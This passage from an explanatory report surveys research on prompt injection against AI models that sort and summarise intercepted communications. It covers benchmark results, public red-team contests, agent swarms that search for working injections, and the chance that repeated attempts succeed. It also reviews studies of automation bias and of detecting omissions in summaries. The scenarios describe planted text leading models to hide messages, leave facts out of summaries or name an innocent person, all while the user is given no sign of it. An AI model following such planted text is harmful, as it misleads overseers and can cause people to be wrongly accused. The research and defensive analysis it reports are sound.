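| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
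| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed injection even with no defence, so the fixed test could not show whether any defence helped it. PIGuard did best overall for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. When the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

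The attack on DataSentinel is the closest to triage, because it changed a label and used no tools. The operator had asked the model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to classify the text as spam or normal instead, or the reverse. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, and the detector let the text through. Nasr and colleagues point out that this attack keeps the output format but redefines the operator's terms.

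Human contestants did better than the search. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. Most individual attempts failed, and against GPT-5 Mini often fewer than one submission in 100 worked, but with several hundred people trying, some still succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the plan before the model receives untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed in most of their scenarios.

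Developers have since trained models against attackers that adapt during training. He et al. rewarded their attacking model for finding varied methods as well as successful ones. Six adaptive attacks then each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the defended models, with average success rates of 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on another. *RAISED* (2026) tests a different training method. Its adaptive attack failed because the attacking program received no signal to learn from, so the paper does not count this failure as evidence that the defence works.

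*SecPO* (2026) found that such training raised the average number of attempts per successful attack on an open model with 27 billion weights from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. A monitored group could still easily afford that. In one set of tests, the model also finished the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

### A public contest

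*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack normally counted only if the model did something harmful and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A monitored group would similarly want the office's model to leave important material out of its summaries.

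Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see whether attacks that beat one model would also beat others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had beaten, so a text that works once in rehearsal may not work again.

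Contestants had more information than most real attackers. They could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the model take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the measured success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### Teams of attacking agents

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a test in which AI agents carried out the attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to do a job for a user. In their example, the user wants to book a chemistry tutor, and the attacker plants text in the booking tool's reply to make the model record a particular blood pressure and pulse with an unrelated health tool. An attack succeeded only if the model called the right tool with the right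 numbers and almost exactly the right text.

The goals were random and harmless because a model may refuse a harmful one, such as deleting someone's files, even if it would follow a planted instruction to do something innocuous. Harmless goals therefore test whether the model follows planted instructions at all. They also suit the case of the monitoring office, because giving a message a low score is routine and a model has no reason to refuse it as harmful.

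For each scenario, eight teams of two agents searched for a text that worked. Each team started with a suggested strategy, usually drawn from earlier successes against an older Gemini model. Agents could consult a ranking of the best attempts and leave notes for one another. Each agent could test 20 texts, for a total of 320 per scenario. A text that got the model to call the right tool with the wrong numbers earned a partial score, so the agents could tell when they were getting closer.

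The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

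Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13 scenarios within the first 150 attempts and in another 21 after that. A test that stopped at 150 attempts would have missed most of these failures, and a longer search might have found more.

The attacker's ability mattered as much as its persistence. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when three smaller Gemini models attacked it. As an attacker, Argon abandoned weak ideas sooner and was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary part of the user's job. A monitored group with no technical skill could in principle use a strong public model to do this work, although Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers that might stop an ordinary customer.

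They also switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models, so the table does not show how often an attack on the finished product would work. The bottom three models are leading open models that an agency could run on an isolated network. All three are Chinese, so a Western agency might well avoid them, but the results suggest that isolation can mean accepting a model that resists injections poorly.

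### Why a score under 1% can also be right

Kurakin and colleagues also report that attacks transferred from Gray Swan's contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

One explanation for the gap is that the contest attacks are now a fixed list that contestants wrote for older models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that Gray Swan also gave each AI company the attacks on its own models so that it could train defences. Newer models may have learned from some of these attacks.

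The two figures also count different things. The contest figure is the share of single attempts that worked, while Gemini 4 Argon's 34% failure rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 320 attempts worked. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.13% per attempt would be enough to break 34% of scenarios over 320 attempts. The agents learned as they went, so those assumptions do not hold, but the calculation shows that a model can stop more than 99% of attempts and still fail in a third of scenarios.

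The goals also differed. Contestants had to make a model do something harmful, which its developers had trained it to avoid, while DeepMind's agents tried to trigger harmless actions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, found the same pattern with injections they collected from web pages that a deployed browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Unmodified, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. After a program had revised each one up to 63 times, the rates were 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for five other models.

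### Attacking a system without seeing its answers

All the successful searches relied on feedback. The attacker saw the model's response and usually a score, and some detectors also returned a confidence figure. More feedback helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of the scenarios in 150 attempts when it attacked Gemini 4 Argon without seeing Argon's reasoning, but it broke 8% when it could see that reasoning. Nasr and colleagues found that their search was close to random guessing when the only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded or failed.

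A monitored group is not told whether its injection worked. If the police do not arrive, the injection may have worked, the model might not have flagged the message anyway, or an analyst may be reading everything and waiting. Prison inmates learn more because staff act on what they hear, so inmates can compare which calls led to punishment. Attackers are therefore more likely to adapt to monitoring in prisons than to foreign interception.

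A tip-off gives the group much better feedback, because it shows that a model is reading and that this wording works. Cutting the model off from the internet therefore also removes the group's best way to learn this.

Otherwise the group has to rehearse on public models and rely on its attacks transferring. Gray Swan's results suggest that success against a weak model predicts little about success against a strong one, while attacks that work on the strongest model often work on others. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that pop-ups tuned against one web agent also misled others without further attempts.

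In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks. Sonnet 5, the most resistant, failed on about 314, so roughly nine in ten of the tasks that defeated it also defeated the other six. Chen and colleagues tuned the attacks for each model separately, so a single text might not have beaten them all. But the models clearly share weaknesses, which makes checking one model with another less useful.

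A rehearsal for the monitoring office would also be less accurate than these tests, because the group would have to guess the scoring criteria, the cutoff and the software around the model, and its message might be translated before the model reads it. None of these studies tested attackers who had to guess all of that and then had a single try at an unseen system. Foreign governments are better placed to rehearse than a criminal gang, because their own intelligence services may run similar software.

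These tests, like most tests of defences, mainly counted tool calls, but *BrowseSafe++* also covered changes to answers. When the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, adapted attacks succeeded 41% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. When the goal was to change something outside the answer, such as a file or message, the rates were 8% and 29%. This fits the earlier finding that models resist orders better than false information, and suggests that tests of tool calls understate the danger to an office that mainly sorts and summarises. However, the benchmark's answers came from web pages, and the tests did not measure whether a model had left out one fact among many.

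### A hundred tries

If each injected message has a 1% chance of misleading the office's model, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 messages fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. At ten messages a day, the group would need ten days to send all 100.

Published attack success rates for repeated attempts are lower than they would be if each attempt were independent. The table compares the published and expected rates, using figures from Gray Swan's tests reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

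| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one mostly fail. The calculation therefore overstates the office's risk over long runs, though not by much over short ones. Other companies' models did worse than Opus 5 in the same test. Attacks on the best of them succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

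Every attempt also risks discovery. If the office's software has a 5% chance of flagging each injected message, the chance that it flags none of the 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. On average it would flag five. If the group keeps going until either a message succeeds or the software flags one, the chance that a success comes first is about one in six.

In a laboratory, one success is enough because the attacker sees it and can reuse the text. In the monitoring office, a 1% success rate would hide one message in 100 on average, but the group would not know which one, and it might be unimportant. The 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts matters most for attacks that need only one success, such as a tip-off.

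Flags, like successes, may not be independent. If the group sends the same wording 100 times, the detector may miss it every time and the model may ignore it every time. Varying the wording makes both at least one success and at least one flag more likely.

Unlike the defenders in these tests, the office can respond after the attacker. Nasr and colleagues' title refers to the attacker's chance to study a defence and respond to it. The sender of an intercepted message cannot change it after sending it, but the office can process its archive again with a newer model. Gray Swan's collected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, and the rate for recent Gemini models is below 1%. A second pass a year later could recover many of the messages that injections had hidden, though too late for time-sensitive warnings such as one about Friday's meeting.

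## Studies of human reviewers

Agencies and vendors promise human review, but reviewers can correct mistakes only in the material the model passes on to them. Suppose again that planted text pushes seven of the group's ten messages below the monitoring office's cutoff. The other three are among the 200 that the staff open. A careful reader could recognise those three as important, and could also dismiss harmless messages that the model had wrongly flagged. Even if the staff make no mistakes, the office misses the seven below the cutoff, because nobody opens them.

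*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a hypothetical calculation to illustrate a limit of human review. It assumes security software that detects 98.4% of attacks and raises false alarms 14.3% of the time, and analysts who recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. If the analysts can check only 12% of the alerts, the false alarm rate is 12.6% and the final detection rate is 97.1%. If they check every alert, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but detection also falls, to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they review. Adding analysts can't raise detection above the software's 98.4%.

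*Automation bias* is excessive reliance on a machine's output. It produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Both occur in aviation and monitoring work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Unlike a pilot, who can check the instruments, the office's staff have nothing in front of them that would reveal an unflagged problem.

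### Wrong advice in a military task

Most experiments measure errors of commission. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

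Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little, and 16% among those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers to match the AI more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. These differences are modest. Changing an answer is not an error when the advice is right, so the figures measure willingness to follow an AI's advice better than vulnerability to being misled by it.

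Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They report that cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, they estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

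They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which probably overstates how much people distrust AI. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, about the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice. It therefore seems to include cases where cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

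Two features of the task probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in the monitoring office. Participants always answered before seeing the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they decide first. In the easier rounds, they could also check the advice against the picture. To check a translated summary of a phone call, an analyst needs the recording and someone who speaks the language.

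Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold. Wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment in 29. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but not more frequent. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online participants judged matters they had no stake in.

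### Analysts using language models

There is less research on intelligence work itself. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions. Fourteen had a language-model tool that answered questions and summarised articles, and 15 had only keyword search. The researchers marked the answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who took almost four hours on average.

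The soldiers with the tool scored higher overall, mostly on short factual questions. The tool made no significant difference on questions that needed a longer argument. Its search also gave wrong answers to two trick questions whose correct answers were "none" and "nothing". One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that might answer the question. An analyst who asks such a tool who organised a plot may therefore get a name even when the messages contain no evidence of an organiser. A planted false lead would give the model a name to return.

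In *VisPile* (2025), six US intelligence analysts each used a document tool built on GPT-3.5 for an hour while researchers watched. The analysts mostly tried the functions that let them avoid reading, and one remarked that the tool had "a lot of features for not reading documents". They were also wary, and several checked the model's statements using a button that linked them to documents. The button did not help with omissions. When the model failed to give one analyst a fact that was in the documents, the analyst could not tell whether the documents lacked it or the model had missed it.

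In the study, six people tried an old model for an hour, so the results cannot show how analysts behave after a year of daily use. Yet even these wary users had no quick way to check for omissions.

### Looking for what a summary left out

Doctors have more experience of this problem because many now use AI to write clinical notes. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites an evaluation, with no attacker involved, in which clinicians checked 147 AI summaries of patients' records and found 46 omissions and five invented statements. If intelligence summaries contain these errors in the same proportions, an omission caused by prompt injection would look like the most common kind of ordinary mistake.

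Human review can work well in medicine. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the doctor who checks a note was usually present for the conversation, unlike an analyst reviewing an intercepted call. *For the record* also suggests that omissions may be harder to catch than errors, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. However, in one experiment with planted mistakes, physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as plain errors.

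*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment and tests whether a second model could do the checking. The researchers made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing, adding or altering one fact. Eight designs of AI judge then compared the notes with transcripts of the consultations. By chance, a judge would score the flawed note below the accurate one 50% of the time. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing.

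Changing the wording of the request did not help much. Detection improved when the model had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, and in the monitoring office the model that listed the facts would itself have to process the planted text.

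*From authoring to editing* points out that human review protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and the review happens, and that published evidence does not establish either. An intelligence office could measure both by adding test messages with known contents to its intake, then counting how many the model drops and how many summary errors the staff catch.

### The model as an insider

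In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, Graves (2026) argues that an AI system used in analysis needs the kind of scrutiny that agencies give their own officers to catch spies. Graves compares the model with Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union for decades and was dangerous partly because he worked within the system that turned information into judgments. A model that ranks and summarises reports also affects what analysts believe, whether or not it has motives. Graves wants officers inside each agency to track what data an AI agent has used and which reports it has influenced, and to re-vet the agent regularly.

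Graves is mainly concerned with models that misbehave without outside interference, and leaves software vulnerabilities to cybersecurity. Prompt injection falls between the two, because nobody breaks into the system but someone outside it benefits, as Moscow did from Philby. The analogy also fails because Philby served Moscow for years, while a model misled by one message normally processes the next one as usual. An officer who looked for a pattern of disloyalty in the model's general behaviour might find nothing, so vetting for injection has to examine individual messages.

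Analysts already deal with sources who lie. They compare several sources, grade how reliable each one is, and go back to the raw material when something seems wrong. The foreword to a report by the British research centre CETaS (2024) says that source validation applies as much to AI systems as to traditional sources. The UK government says that its Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the report.

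Comparing sources should help analysts catch a planted false lead, because they have reason to doubt a meeting that only one person mentions. It helps less if one model has summarised all the sources together, since text planted in one can change what the model reports about the others. Grading sources for reliability helps analysts discount a known liar's claims, but an injection affects the model before analysts apply the grade. By then the model may have rewritten the claim as a neutral sentence in the agency's own style, so the software would have to keep the sender's name and grade attached to it.

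Re-reading randomly chosen raw material is the one method here that needs no other clue to find messages the model wrongly dropped. Suppose the group hides seven messages every day and staff use 20 of their 200 daily review slots for messages drawn at random from those the model set aside. They have about a 1.4% chance of drawing at least one hidden message on any day, 35% over a month and 72% over three months. This could expose a long campaign, but it is too slow to stop most single urgent messages. Readers of raw text can be good at spotting injections. In *VerificAgent* (2025), 13 of 60 planted rules got past automated filters, and human reviewers caught all 13.

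No published experiment seems to have tested whether source grading protects analysts from a manipulated summary. Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University argues in a CIA journal (2026) that analysts under time pressure may accept AI-generated text uncritically, and that existing tradecraft, the profession's rules for analysis, has no way to audit AI's influence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, found no paper in which a language model system fully met the standard for verified intelligence. That standard requires a source for every claim, calibrated confidence, disclosure of any disagreements between sources, and an analyst who checks for errors and hostile content.

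### The person wrongly accused

Suppose the group's planted text makes the model name a neighbour as the organiser. The neighbour appears in an alert, so a reviewer has a chance to correct the mistake. If reviewers followed wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets, about eight in 100 such accusations would get past a first check. The real share could be much higher if the reviewer sees only the model's summary, because it contains the accusation but not the evidence against it.

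Small changes of tone may matter too. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, AI summaries changed the sentiment of 26.5% of the product reviews in one study, and people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review. Opening an investigation is a much more serious decision than buying a product, and investigators have more reason to check, but a summary that described the neighbour as "evasive" could still affect how they interpreted the rest of the material.

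An accusation that passes review can also lead to more apparent evidence for it. The agency collects more of the neighbour's calls, and a model may then summarise them with the accusation in the same input, which makes ordinary remarks about money or travel look relevant. A second analyst who finds several reports about the neighbour may count them as separate sources, although they all began with one planted sentence.

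People can do little about being wrongly suspected, because they rarely know that an intelligence agency is watching them and legal exemptions limit what they can find out. An agency can act on a suspicion without a prosecution, for example by refusing a visa or sharing a name with another government, and prison staff can punish an inmate without a trial. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, found that LEO Technologies promised human review of every finding in its press release, but advertised a voice search on its product page that removed the need for manual checking.

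There is no public case of a prompt injection falsely implicating someone. Such a case would look like an ordinary model error unless somebody found the planted text.

### What the office would have to record

An investigator would need more than the finished report to find the injected text. Pfaff asks agencies to mark AI's contributions, describe the prompts and keep audit logs. The logs would have to include the collected material, because it contains the injection.

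| Record | What it would let an investigator do |
|---|---|
| The original recording or file | Compare it with the transcript and translation |
| The model's complete input, including other people's messages | Find the planted text and whatever it affected |
| The model's version, settings and output | Run the same step again |
| Scores of messages that nobody opened | Find wrongly dropped messages |
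| What each reviewer opened, and what they changed | Learn whether anyone checked the original |
| Every later report that used the output | Correct the accusation wherever it spread |

With these records, the office could test the accusation. If the summary covered fifty messages, it could run the model fifty more times, leaving out a different message each time. If the neighbour's name disappeared only when one particular message was missing, that message would be the likely cause. Because the same input can produce different answers, the office should repeat each run, perhaps twenty times. A computer could easily handle the resulting 1,000 runs.

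The experiment can fail if two messages carry the same injection, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The office would then have to remove messages in groups, such as all those from one sender. The experiment also cannot distinguish an injection from real evidence, since removing a truthful message about the neighbour would make the name disappear too. A person still has to read the message, in the original language if possible.

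Keeping these records intrudes on the privacy of people with nothing to hide, who send most of the 10,000 daily messages. The office would have to keep their words, scores and summaries long enough for somebody to question a report, which might be years. Rules that require agencies to delete innocent people's messages quickly protect their privacy, but they could also destroy the evidence that would clear someone like the neighbour.
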